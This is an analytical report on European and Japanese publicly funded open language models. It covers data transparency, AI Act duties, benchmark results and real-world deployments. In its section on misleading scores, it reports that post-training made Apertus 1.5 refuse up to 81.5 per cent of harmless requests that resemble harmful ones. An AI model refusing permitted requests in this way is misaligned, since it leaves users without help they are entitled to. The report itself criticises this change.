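The Apertus team's figures allow only a rough estimate of the number of German tokens. About 6 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens were not English, and most of these came from FineWeb-2, where German is one of six languages that together supply 60 per cent of the documents. If the six languages had equal shares and German documents were of average length, German would have about 600 billion tokens. The filters are known. They apply opt-outs retroactively, replace some personal data and remove the most toxic documents. An outsider can get an exact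 count by running the team's scripts on the German part of the collection.

OpenEuroLLM publishes a token count for each language in its data repository on GitHub. Its announcement gives only a combined total of about 2 trillion tokens for all languages other than English. German is one of the easier languages to look up in the repository because it has a single label, whereas the data mix has three labels for varieties of Latvian and two each for Estonian, Albanian and Norwegian. The counts don't cover the last fifth of the training run, because the consortium has not yet published the text for that phase.

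LLM-jp-4 is not designed for German, and Japanese, English and code made up about 97 per cent of its pretraining text. Outsiders can trace the Japanese data almost completely, because the published sampling weights show how much was used and only two of the sources are closed to them.

### Two transparency indexes

The European Open Source AI Index, which researchers in the Netherlands maintain, is meant to expose models that their makers call open without good reason. Its editors look for specific items, link to the evidence, and mark each item as open, partly open or closed. The European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM* (2026) covers the 22B model and has 12 criteria in three groups:

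- Availability covers the data and weights of both the base model and the tuned model, and the training code.
- Documentation covers descriptions of the code and the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet, which is a structured account of how a dataset was made.
- Access covers the licence.

For EuroLLM-22B, the editors found evidence on ten criteria but no peer-reviewed paper or datasheet. The pretraining data probably counts as partly open, since the editors say the technical report documents it but don't link to any files.

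That verdict was already out of date, because the EuroLLM team had announced the release of its web dataset in February 2026, a month before the editors last updated the site's content. For training code, the editors cite a public fine-tuning program, although the team had also published its own version of the pretraining software. The site invites corrections, but an index that depends on volunteers to report changes will often lag behind such releases.

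The index entry comes from a version generated on 9 April 2026, six days after the release of LLM-jp-4 and before Soofi S and Prelude came out. By the index's criteria, Apertus has at least one item that EuroLLM lacked, because a conference version of its report appeared in July. The three grades are also too coarse for some comparisons. LLM-jp-4 and EuroLLM-22B would presumably both count as partly open, although the LLM-jp-4 release is missing only a small part of its Japanese text and EuroLLM has published only one part of the EuroLLM-22B corpus.

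Droste and colleagues cite the people behind the index for a stricter European definition of open source AI, under which every training token must be redistributable. They say that Soofi S falls short of it in exactly one component, the Genios archive, because every other source is publicly obtainable. But most web text, though anyone can download it, has no licence allowing redistribution. If the definition requires legal permission, Soofi S falls much further short, and so do Apertus, EuroLLM, Prelude and Olmo 3.

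The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, covers none of the five projects in its 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. It scores large commercial developers on 100 questions, including ones about labour, computing, usage policies and effects on users. The closest model it has scored is BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions, which got 53 points in 2023. Meta's Llama 2, whose training data was undisclosed, got 54. A high score can therefore reflect good documentation of distribution and use, and is a poor guide to whether outsiders can inspect the training data.

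### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 53 lists four. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to firms that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs from text mining;
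- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models, such as the first EuroLLM 9B, have until August 2027 to comply.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence allows anyone to use, change and distribute the model, and if the weights and basic documentation are public. Providers of such models outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there, a requirement that would otherwise apply to the Swiss and Japanese projects. The copyright policy and the public summary are still compulsory, because published weights do not reveal what data a model was trained on.

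The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for the computation is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor is 6 because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token and four when the software calculates how to adjust the weight. For Apertus 70B this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴, somewhat below the limit. EuroLLM-22B, Prelude, Soofi S and LLM-jp-4 8B all come to about 5 × 10²³, which is a twentieth of the limit but more than the 10²³ operations that the European Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A dense Soofi model with 100 billion parameters, trained on the same 27 trillion tokens, would have reached 1.6 × 10²⁵ and lost the exemption.

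Soofi S may not qualify for the exemption yet either, since its partners had not settled on a permissive licence when they gave outsiders access. It is less clear how the Act treats a preview limited to selected companies.

At least two of the five projects have published the summary. Cornelißen reports that one accompanies Prelude's description on Hugging Face, and the Swiss team links to one from the pages of the first Apertus models. The EuroLLM and LLM-jp teams do not mention one in their lists of releases, though they may have published one elsewhere. Droste and colleagues do not list one among their contributions, but their tables cover most of what it would contain.

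Under the Commission's template, providers report the model's name and type of data, a broad size range, the main public datasets, any licensed or synthetic data, the websites they crawled themselves, and the steps they took to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. This is a real change for a company that discloses nothing else, but it adds less for a project that has published a full report. The list of crawled websites, the most revealing item, covers only a provider's own crawling, while these projects take most of their web text from collections that others made. The template does not include tokens per language, so it would not have helped with the German example.

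The summary is still useful because it provides a common format and includes facts that engineers tend to leave out. For example, the EuroLLM team's description of its filters covers quality and formatting but mentions no step for opt-outs. The copyright duty does less for transparency, because the Act requires providers to have a policy but not to publish it in full.

### Why developers often cannot republish the text

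Copyright is the most common obstacle to publishing training data, because the European exceptions that allow training on copyrighted text do not allow developers to redistribute it. Common Crawl makes its archive available for download, but its terms give users no rights in the pages. A developer who publishes a cleaned version therefore relies on the copyright owners' tolerance or on a more permissive legal system. Contracts, such as Soofi's for the Genios articles, can prohibit redistribution entirely.

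Even freely licensed text can contain personal data, which is a separate problem. If someone asks for their details to be removed, a developer can delete them from its own copy of the text, but not from copies that other people have downloaded.

### Whether a rebuild script is enough

A rebuild script downloads named collections, applies the developer's filters and mixes the results in the same proportions. The developer redistributes no text, and each user is responsible for their own copy.

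These projects' scripts start from stored collections, so it matters less if the original web pages disappear. A page that vanished in 2020 is still in FineWeb-2 if an earlier crawl captured it. However, the collections themselves can be withdrawn. Soofi's recipe takes most of its text from NVIDIA's datasets, so if NVIDIA withdrew them, as the hosts of the Pile did with that dataset, the scripts would have little left to work on.

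Some inputs also change without disappearing. The Apertus team removed pages based on websites' crawler rules from January 2025. Those rules have since changed, so the script needs a saved copy of them to remove the same pages. Small differences also add up when a step depends on another language model, as LLM-jp found when it remade a mathematics corpus.

Careful record-keeping reduces these problems. OpenEuroLLM's *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* gives example scripts for downloading a specific version of a dataset, validating it and compiling statistics on it. The EuroLLM team lists the version of each of its translation collections. Developers could also publish a hash for every document, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character does. A user could then confirm that a rebuilt page matches the original, and a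 newspaper could check whether an exact copy of an article was in the corpus. However, a hash cannot be used to recover missing text or to identify an article that a filter has trimmed.

Losing a few per cent of the pages matters little to someone training a similar model, since the rest still has much the same mix of languages and subjects. Repeating a run exactly requires the original files and their order, so researchers who study training closely tend to prefer corpora like Olmo 3's.

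A rebuilt corpus is least useful to auditors, because the pages most likely to be missing are the ones they most want to see. These are pages whose owners objected or that contained something private or illegal. If a publisher gets its articles removed from a collection and then sues, the rebuilt corpus will no longer contain the evidence.

Controlled access to the original text works better than a script for that purpose. LLM-jp's release levels already allow a search tool that shows extracts, and BigScience let researchers apply for access to the datasets it held back. Either arrangement needs an institution to keep the files and answer requests for years after training, which a project may be unable to promise once its funding has ended.

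## How well the models perform

The publicly funded models are about as good as other fully open models, worse at most tasks than open-weight models of the same size, and far behind the strongest models of late 2026. They lead in a few small languages. Nearly all the scores come from the teams that built the models, who also chose the tests and the models to compare against.

### Compared with other fully open models

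*Apertus 1.5*, a technical report from October 2026, has the widest comparison. The Apertus team tested the post-trained versions of all the models itself, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The scores are percentages. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, MATH contains competition maths problems, and HumanEval contains short Python programming tasks. IFEval measures how often answers follow instructions such as a word limit. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is an open-weight model, and the others are fully open.

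| | Apertus 1.5 8B | Olmo 3 7B | EuroLLM 9B | Qwen3.5 9B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | EuroLLM 22B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 70.5 | 67.1 | 62.0 | 83.7 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 69.0 | 89.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 41.2 | 59.4 | 31.1 | 71.4 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 38.0 | 74.9 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 68.8 | 81.6 | 38.8 | 88.3 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 51.6 | 96.2 |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 87.1 | 82.8 | 66.0 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 71.2 | 88.0 |
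| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 59.4 | 46.4 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 58.2 | 83.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 64.6 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 66.3 | 74.3 |

The small Apertus model beats Olmo 3 7B at following instructions and on most tests of general knowledge and of other languages, but trails it by 13 points on code and 18 on mathematics. The 70B model does less well for its size. It trails Olmo 3.1 on knowledge, mathematics and code, though Olmo 3.1 has less than half as many parameters. K2-V2, a fully open 70B model from a university in Abu Dhabi, is further ahead of it, scoring 88.1 on MMLU and 72.4 on MATH. Even so, both Apertus models have improved a great deal since 2025, when the 8B version scored 60.6 on MMLU and 19.0 on MATH.

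The EuroLLM team calls its 22B model competitive with models of comparable size. In the Apertus team's tests, it did roughly as well as the first Apertus 70B, which is three times as large, and better on mathematics and code. It scored well below Olmo 3.1 32B in every row of the table except the one about Switzerland.

Soofi S has no general release after post-training, so its published scores are for the base model. Droste and colleagues tested it against 15 other open base models, using the same questions and settings for all of them, and averaged the results in English and German:

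| Base model | English average | German average |
|---|---|---|
| Soofi S 30B-A3B | 77.3 | 85.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| Apertus 70B (first version) | 71.1 | 79.4 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 68.9 | 76.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B (NVIDIA) | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 81.3 | 87.6 |

Soofi S beat the fully open models in both languages. Its lead in English was small, and Olmo 3 was better at reading comprehension and slightly better at recalling facts.

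OpenEuroLLM has compared Prelude, also a base model, with Apertus 8B. According to ICTjournal's *Un nouveau modèle d’IA européen marche sur les traces d’Apertus* (2026), Prelude averaged 0.67 on multilingual tests, against 0.63 for Apertus, and 0.68 on English tests, against 0.58. The larger lead in English fits Prelude's training mix, which is four fifths English, mathematics and code. ICTjournal does not specify which version of Apertus OpenEuroLLM used.

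### Compared with open-weight models of the same size

Qwen3.5 9B scores 13 points higher than Apertus 1.5 8B on MMLU, 20 on HumanEval and 30 on MATH, but slightly lower on instruction following. Among the larger models, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 90.5 on MMLU, 78.7 on MATH and 92.0 on HumanEval, with less than half the parameters of Apertus 70B.

Apertus 1.5 8B, released in July 2026, scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, on 14 of the 19 tests in the team's main comparison. Apertus 1.5 70B scored lower than Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, on 17 of the 19. By this rough measure, the small model is somewhat less than two years behind companies' models of its size, and the large one is more than a year and a half behind.

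Soofi S comes closest to its open-weight rivals. It trails Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which activates about as many parameters per token, by 4 points in English and 2.3 in German. The gap is much wider in German competition mathematics, where Soofi S scored 56.0 and Qwen 76.5. Soofi S had the best HumanEval score of the five models in the open-weight comparison. However, it came third, behind Nemotron and Qwen, on LBPP, a coding test designed to avoid problems that models have already seen. Its HumanEval lead may therefore be partly due to familiarity with that kind of problem.

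LLM-jp used a different kind of test. MT-Bench consists of open questions with a follow-up, and another model marks each answer out of ten. JST's *NII develops new domestic LL trained on a high-quality corpus* (2026), an article from Japan's science and technology agency, gives these marks from OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 7.82 | 7.88 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 7.54 | 7.79 |
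| gpt-oss-20b | 7.33 | 7.85 |
| GPT-4o | 7.29 | 7.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.14 | 7.69 |

LLM-jp-4's lead in Japanese on this test probably makes it look better than it is. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated most of the answers that the LLM-jp models learned from, and the judge, also an OpenAI model, may score that style higher. On llm-jp-eval, a collection of 42 datasets that mostly have fixed answers, both LLM-jp-4 models only matched gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B in Japanese.

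Tool use means calling other software, such as a calendar or a database, with the right inputs. On a standard test of tool use, Apertus 1.5 70B scored 70.1, compared with 71.6 for Llama 3.3 70B, 73.8 for Olmo 3.1 32B and 31.1 for EuroLLM 9B. The first Apertus 70B usually failed when a request needed several calls at once. The new version gets 88 per cent of the basic cases right, but the 8B model is still weak at them. The Apertus team left out the parts of the test that run over several turns, so the scores do not show whether any of these models can complete a longer task. At launch, hosting companies made users choose between tool use and reasoning.

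### Compared with the strongest models of late 2026

Most of the teams' main comparisons include only models with downloadable weights. LLM-jp included a closed model, GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it in May 2024. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

The gap between the public models and the best models has to be inferred from other evidence. Other open-weight models of similar size already perform much better, and companies can build much larger ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many parameters as Apertus 70B, and Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are themselves four months behind the best closed ones.

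The largest measured gap between these models and others is in difficult mathematics. With reasoning switched on, Apertus 1.5 70B solved 28 per cent of the problems in the AIME 2024 competition and the 8B model solved 23 per cent, while Olmo 3.1 32B solved 80 per cent. Closed models were solving nearly every AIME problem by the end of 2025. The gap is smaller in general knowledge, partly because the best models have little room left to improve on tests such as MMLU. The public projects have published too little about long, multi-step tasks, where companies now focus, to measure the gap there.

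### Do they do better in smaller languages?

Romansh translation is the clearest success. The Apertus team asked bilingual people, mostly its own members and their contacts, to rate translations on a scale of 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced them. From German into Sursilvan, one of the written forms of Romansh, Apertus 1.5 8B scored 77.1, the first version of Apertus 51.8, EuroLLM-22B 3.5 and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B 0. Gemma 4 31B was not in this test, but it scored lower than Apertus on an automatic measure in all six forms of Romansh.

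Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh, credits the improvement to its cooperation with the University of Zurich, according to persoenlich.com's *Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische* (2026). The university had developed a translation system for the organisation, and the Apertus team drew on its training material and research. Swiss German dialects did not improve in the same way. Bernese still scored only 34 and the St. Gallen dialect 28.

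EuroLLM-22B was designed for the official EU languages, and it translates from English into most of them about as well as Gemma 4 31B, a larger American model, and into some of the smaller ones better. The Apertus team compared the two using chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a human one. Across 20 official languages, not counting Spanish, EuroLLM led in ten and trailed in ten, and the difference was under three points in 17. In the other three, Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian, EuroLLM led by 12, 5 and 3 points. Gemma 4 did unusually badly on that Estonian test, but EuroLLM also led by 5 points on a second one. The comparison did not include Maltese and Irish, which have even less text than these three languages.

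Translation between the large European languages has little room left for improvement. On Swiss government texts in German, French, Italian and English, Apertus 1.5 8B scored within 0.6 points of Gemma 4 31B in all twelve translation directions, on an automatic quality scale of 0 to 100.

Large general models often lead in non-European languages. Apertus covers far more languages than any other model here, yet Gemma 4 31B beat Apertus 8B by 14 points in translation into both Tamil and Tanzanian Swahili, and by 15 into Urdu. Size explains only part of the gap, since the older Gemma 3 12B was also ahead in all three. Apertus 1.5 8B did worse in these languages than the first version, so training on new skills seems to have weakened its ability in some languages.

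Soofi S has the same layers as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and much of the same English training data, so comparing their German results is a cleaner test. Soofi S scored 15 points higher than Nemotron on a test of German proficiency, 7 higher on everyday common sense in German and 4.6 higher on the German average, and it did no worse on the English average. But Qwen3.5, which is not a German specialist, beat Soofi S by 5 points on the proficiency test and tied with it on INCLUDE-DE, a set of regional questions from sources such as German driving-licence exams.

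Local knowledge is harder to gain than fluent language. On the Apertus team's own questions about Switzerland, Gemma 4 31B scored 77.8 and Apertus 1.5 70B scored 69.8. Companies' models seem to have so much general knowledge that they can outperform the Swiss model even on questions about Switzerland.

The Apertus team writes that its 8B model trails Qwen3.5 9B by 13 points on English knowledge but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural tests. Two or three points is about the median gap over the twelve tests, but the average gap is six. Apertus is 14 to 15 points behind on Global-MMLU and INCLUDE-44, the two broadest knowledge tests.

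### Translated questions and the EU MMLU

Many multilingual tests are machine-translated from English. They keep their original subjects, and their wording can be clumsy, which may make the questions harder or give away the answer.

In 2026 the European Commission's translation department released EU MMLU, a test designed to avoid clumsy translations. The department had just published its own model, adapted from Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, and wanted a reliable way to measure performance across languages. Slator (2026), a language-industry news site, reports that the department's professional translators and students from a European network of translation degree programmes translated the questions from scratch and revised one another's work. The first release has more than 1,000 questions and covers 16 official EU languages, with the others to follow. Anyone may reuse the test if they credit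 the source.

Slator's account includes no scores on the new test. The test can measure better than existing benchmarks whether a model understands good Estonian or Greek. It will be less useful for measuring knowledge of Estonia or Greece, because its questions are based on MMLU, which American researchers wrote in English.

### Why the other scores mislead

Small changes in how a team runs a test can shift scores by more than the differences between models. The Soofi team at first cut off answers after 1,024 tokens or at the first blank line, and Soofi S scored 9.8 on a set of 500 mathematics problems. When the team raised the limit and stopped cutting answers off at blank lines, the score rose to 79.4. The same changes raised Nemotron 3 Nano's score from 5.6 to 64.0.

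The Apertus and Soofi reports give very different scores to the same models. On HumanEval, base Olmo 3 32B scores 92.3 in the Apertus report and 63.0 in the Soofi report. The first version of Apertus 70B scores 55.9 in one report and 30.2 in the other, though both rank it below Olmo. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the ranking changes too. EuroLLM-22B scores 55.8 in the Apertus report, slightly ahead of Apertus 70B, but 25.1 in the Soofi report, 40 points behind it. EuroLLM also scores 62.6 on a corrected German version of GSM8K in the Soofi report, so its low English score is probably due to the format of its answers rather than its arithmetic.

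The same model can have different scores within one report. The finished Apertus 1.5 8B scores 68.8 on HumanEval in the comparison with its rivals and 85.5 in the record of its post-training, presumably because the settings differed. Automatic measures can also badly misrepresent translation quality. For translation into Serbian in the Cyrillic alphabet, the first Apertus 8B scored 54.9 and Apertus 1.5 8B scored 8.2, probably because the new model writes Serbian in Latin letters, so its output shares almost no characters with the reference text.

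Contamination forced the Soofi team to withdraw its GPQA results. A milder form of the problem arises when a team keeps checking the same benchmarks while it develops a model. The Apertus team set aside six benchmarks that it never used to choose between versions. After the first stage of post-training, the 70B model gained an average of 9.0 points on the benchmarks the team had monitored and 3.2 on the six it had set aside. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the gap does not prove that the team tuned the model to the monitored benchmarks, but the smaller gain is a safer guide to how much improvement users will notice.

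The results also depend on which models are compared and with what settings. The EuroLLM team limited its multilingual tests to the languages its model supports, and *EuroLLM-22B* reports running Qwen3 without reasoning. The Apertus team also switched reasoning off for its main comparison. That is fair to models without a reasoning mode, but it leaves out much of the progress since 2024. Apertus 1.5 8B trails Olmo 3 7B by 18 points on MATH with reasoning off, and by 51 points on AIME 2024 with reasoning on.

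Scores for base models are also not directly comparable with scores for instruct models. Scores have been published for the base models of Soofi S and Prelude, and for LLM-jp models that reason before answering. Apertus 1.5 8B scored 62.9 on MMLU as a base model and 70.5 after post-training, a difference as large as those between many of its rivals.

Some differences in score come from very few answers. On a test of 911 extremely hard translations, Apertus 1.5 8B scored 1.32 per cent, twice as much as the 70B model and more than Google Translate. The 8B model got 12 translations right and the 70B model got six.

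Higher average scores can also hide changes that make a model worse for users. The last stages of post-training made Apertus 1.5 much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On a test of such requests, the 8B model's refusals rose from 3.6 to 81.5 per cent and the 70B model's from 2.9 to 67.6 per cent, although some of these requests are reasonable to refuse. The web agency Liip's post on *Apertus 1.5* describes a similar change in a small product test. Both models also still guess too readily about real people and things. The 70B model gave a false answer to 60 per cent of short factual questions, compared with 54 per cent for its predecessor.

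### What explains the gap

Computing power is the explanation the projects mention most. According to OpenEuroLLM (2026), Hajič considers it the main obstacle to the consortium's final models. But scores do not rise consistently with the size of the final training run. Soofi S used about a twelfth as much computation in training as the first Apertus 70B and scored six points higher in both English and German. Droste and colleagues also matched NVIDIA's Nemotron in English using its design and most of its data, which suggests that a public team with the right design and data can do as well as a company. Producing some of that data also took computing power, since NVIDIA had paid to generate large amounts of synthetic text.

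The Apertus team's experiments with opt-outs and licences showed that strict data rules lower performance somewhat, but the rules cannot explain most of the gap in mathematics and code. For version 1.5, the team kept the same rules and trained the 8B base model on another 4 trillion tokens. Its GSM8K score rose from 47.2 to 66.2 and its HumanEval score from 48.6 to 81.8. The first version apparently lacked enough good training data on these subjects, and the team was able to find more within its rules. The base model gained only 3.6 points on general knowledge, so the rules may matter more there.

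Less post-training is a better explanation for the gaps in mathematics and code. Qwen3.5 9B leads Apertus 1.5 8B on HumanEval by 12 points before post-training and by 20 after. On competition mathematics, the lead grows from 21 to 30 points. On MMLU it stays at about 13 or 14, so most of the difference in knowledge already exists at the end of pretraining. These comparisons are rough because the teams prompt base and post-trained models differently, but they fit what the projects have done. LLM-jp used no reinforcement learning for its fourth generation, the EuroLLM team deleted the reasoning from its training examples, and OpenEuroLLM has not yet released a tuned Prelude. The Apertus team added reinforcement learning in version 1.5, and scores for following instructions rose sharply.

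Slow release cycles also contribute to the performance gap. Nearly eleven months passed between the first Apertus and version 1.5, while Alibaba went from Qwen3 to Qwen3.6 in about a year. The Apertus team compared its finished models with Qwen3.5, although it was already using Qwen3.6 as a judge in its experiments.

A slow development cycle also leaves mistakes in place for longer. The Apertus team built Apertus 1.5 70B on the weights of the first version, which it believes was trained with too low a learning rate. Apertus 1.5 70B scores only six points higher on MMLU than Apertus 1.5 8B, while Llama 3.3 70B scores 15 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B.

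## Who uses the models, the data and the papers

Most of the evidence on practical use of these models concerns Apertus, and much of it comes from the project's own staff or universities.

### Downloads and deployments

Apertus was downloaded more than four million times from Hugging Face in its first year, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 derived models.

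Downloads are a poor measure of use because they count how often computers fetch the files. An automated test that fetches a model 50 times a day adds about 18,000 downloads a year, even if nobody reads the model's answers. A public authority can download a model once and serve its whole staff. People who use Apertus on a hosting company's servers are not counted. Four million downloads for 70 known deployments is about 57,000 per deployment, so most downloads must come from automated systems, people trying the model out, or users Lavrovsky has not heard of.

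The number of derived models is also a loose measure, since one may be a medical system and another just a copy with its weights rounded to save memory. Lavrovsky acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the model's potential has turned into real use.

One of the few direct measurements of use comes from Drupal, a program for running websites, which has an add-on that connects a site to Apertus. The usage statistics for *AI Provider Apertus (Public AI)* show between one and four sites using the add-on each week from March to August 2026. The add-on is an early test release, and these figures cover only this one way of reaching the model.

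The Swiss team may soon have better figures. According to *Apertus 1.5*, anyone downloading the new weights must first accept the project's use policy, which also lets the team send updates to the people running the model. The team could count the accounts that have accepted the policy, but it would still not know what they do with the model.

Use of the other projects' models is harder to judge, and the evidence here is not comparable with the Apertus download figure. Soofi S is a gated preview, so its downloads would mostly reflect invited partners. LLM-jp's 2,600 members belong to a research community and may not use its models. The Apertus and Soofi teams both tested their own models against EuroLLM's, so EuroLLM's models have at least been useful to other researchers.

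### Translation, news and medicine

The best-documented deployment is in Ticino, an Italian-speaking Swiss canton whose staff translate sensitive documents between languages including German, French, Romanian and Ukrainian. Staff are allowed to use online services such as DeepL, but must first remove any personal details by hand. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a replacement for these services that runs in the canton's data centre. A local company, Artificialy, built it by fine-tuning Apertus 8B on increasingly selective sets of translation data, ending with human translations and feedback.

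In Artificialy's own tests, Apertus 8B scored 90 per cent before fine-tuning and 94 per cent after. Apertus 70B scored 92 per cent and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4 per cent, apparently both without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore helped in these tests, but they don't establish that Apertus is a better starting point than Llama. About 100 employees were to try the tool first. By September 2026 the canton had decided to move its automated translation to Apertus, and its migration office was expected to benefit most.

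Openness influenced this choice. Artificialy's tool had previously used Mixtral, whose training data is not public. Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computing centre, says that Apertus learned only from text that was free of copyright and released for AI training. That is an overstatement, because the Swiss team accepted ordinary web pages unless their owners had blocked AI crawlers. Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* makes the same mistake. Some users may therefore be choosing Apertus because they believe it comes with a guarantee that its makers never gave.

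The Basel online news outlet Bajour runs Apertus on its own hardware to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter. Its journalists also use an Apertus-based tool to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. According to EPFL's article on *Apertus 1.5*, Bajour is sharing these tools with other newsrooms through the publishing network We.Publish. This kind of search suits a model of moderate ability, because journalists can check each result against the transcript.

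MeditronFO, a framework for building medical language models, uses Apertus as one of several starting models. EPFL researchers developed it and describe it as the first fully open framework of its kind. Since EPFL also helped build Apertus, MeditronFO is weaker evidence of outside demand than Ticino or Bajour.

Two chatbots also offer Apertus to the public. One is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that Current AI, an international partnership for publicly available AI, built in seven weeks. The partnership compared open-weight models on the origin of their data, openness, governance and range of languages, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, which does not list accuracy among the criteria.

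The other is Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Lumo users can select Apertus 1.5 and choose to send feedback on its answers to the researchers. Conversations otherwise stay encrypted. Project co-leader Imanol Schlag calls access to this feedback a turning point for the model. Companies with hundreds of millions of users have long had such feedback. The users who volunteer it will probably not be typical, though, since they chose a privacy-focused product and a Swiss model within it. The team will also have to reconcile training on private feedback with its promise to use only openly available data.

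### Early complaints

Some users called Apertus "unusable" within weeks of its release in September 2025 and said it failed at very basic questions. It gave Bruno Frey, an emeritus professor at the University of Zurich, an incorrect scientific source. The mathematician Xavier Comtesse found many answers that looked accurate but were wrong. In Swissinfo's test, Apertus wrote clumsy Italian and gave a wrong Romansh word for "grandfather". In December, *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that Apertus also reproduced biases found in large commercial systems.

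The developers replied that they had built a foundation for other people's products and had never meant to compete with ChatGPT. That is a fair answer to complaints about missing features but a weaker one to complaints about wrong facts, because the errors carry over into products built on the model. Aldo Podestà, head of the Swiss AI company Giotto.ai, supports the project but asked what use a Romansh-speaking model is if it performs far worse than comparable models on average. Mary-Anne Hartley, a professor at EPFL, replied that speakers of small languages deserve a place in the technology.

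### Liip's tests in Zurich

The web agency Liip has published the most detailed outside test. Its service ZüriCityGPT answers questions about Zurich by finding the passages on the city's official website that seem most relevant and giving them to a language model, which writes the answer. Since September 2025, Liip has run a version with Apertus 70B alongside its main version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and later GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family.

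Liip's software scores every answer from 1 to 6. An answer above 2 counts as acceptable and one above 3 as good. A separate faithfulness score measures how closely the answer sticks to the source documents. In August 2026, Liip published these results for questions from real users:

| Model | Period in 2026 | Answers | Acceptable, per cent | Good, per cent | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
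| GPT-4o-mini | January to June | 3,935 | 98.7 | 70.3 | 0.83 |
| Apertus 1.0 | January to June | 1,466 | 91.5 | 40.2 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31 July to 14 August | 216 | 99.1 | 86.6 | 0.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 25 July to 14 August | 287 | 87.1 | 59.2 | 0.56 |

Apertus 1.5 gave good answers much more often than its predecessor, but the OpenAI model improved almost as much, so the gap in good answers narrowed only from 30 points to 27. The gap in faithfulness hardly changed.

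Liip also asked both systems the same 20 questions on one day. Luna gave the better answer to six, Apertus 1.5 to two, and they tied on 12. Apertus 1.0 had answered all 20 acceptably, while Apertus 1.5 did so for 17, partly because it refuses when the documents do not clearly contain the answer. When asked who the mayor was, Apertus 1.0 named the previous mayor and scored 3, which Liip counts as acceptable. Apertus 1.5 replied that the documents did not name the current mayor and scored 2, which is below the acceptable level, though many cities would prefer that reply.

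In its earlier account of the first eight months, Liip wrote that it could change the language model and keep everything else the same, but its August post describes differences beyond the language model. The Apertus version uses other models to find and rank passages, and gets 16,000 tokens of source text per question, compared with 32,000 for Luna. When a user asked for Zurich's population, the Apertus version's search software ranked statistics from 2010 to 2013 above the current page. The tests therefore compare two complete systems, and some of the difference in faithfulness may come from the search software. Liip could find out how much by running Apertus with the main version's software and the full amount of source text.

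Liip halved the source text because Apertus 70B costs about four times as much per token from its Swiss host as Luna does on Microsoft's cloud. For a service with many users, this price difference could matter as much as quality.

Josef Kruckenberg, who leads Liip's generative AI projects, told Swissinfo that the agency had not used Apertus for clients because the model did not seem ready, and that it was too early to decide about version 1.5. He considers faithfulness the most important criterion. Liip does offer Apertus 1.5 in its own writing tool, TextMate. Artificialy, which sells translation systems, often prefers Apertus for Switzerland's national languages or sensitive documents, but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks.

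### What researchers learned from the checkpoints

Researchers need intermediate checkpoints, not just the final weights, to see when a model learns something. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) used six checkpoints of LLM-jp's 1.8B model, taken between steps 10 and 988,240, to study how a model learns two languages.

For each token, the model's middle layer produces a list of 2,048 numbers, x, which people cannot read directly. The team trained a second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite this list:

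z = TopK(W₁ · (x − b))

x̂ = W₂ · z + b

Here W₁, W₂ and b are learned numbers, and z has 32,768 entries, called features. TopK keeps the 32 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to stand for something recognisable, such as a particular word or the act of defining a term. The team trained one autoencoder per checkpoint, collected up to 50 texts that activated each feature most strongly, and checked whether the texts were English, Japanese or mixed.

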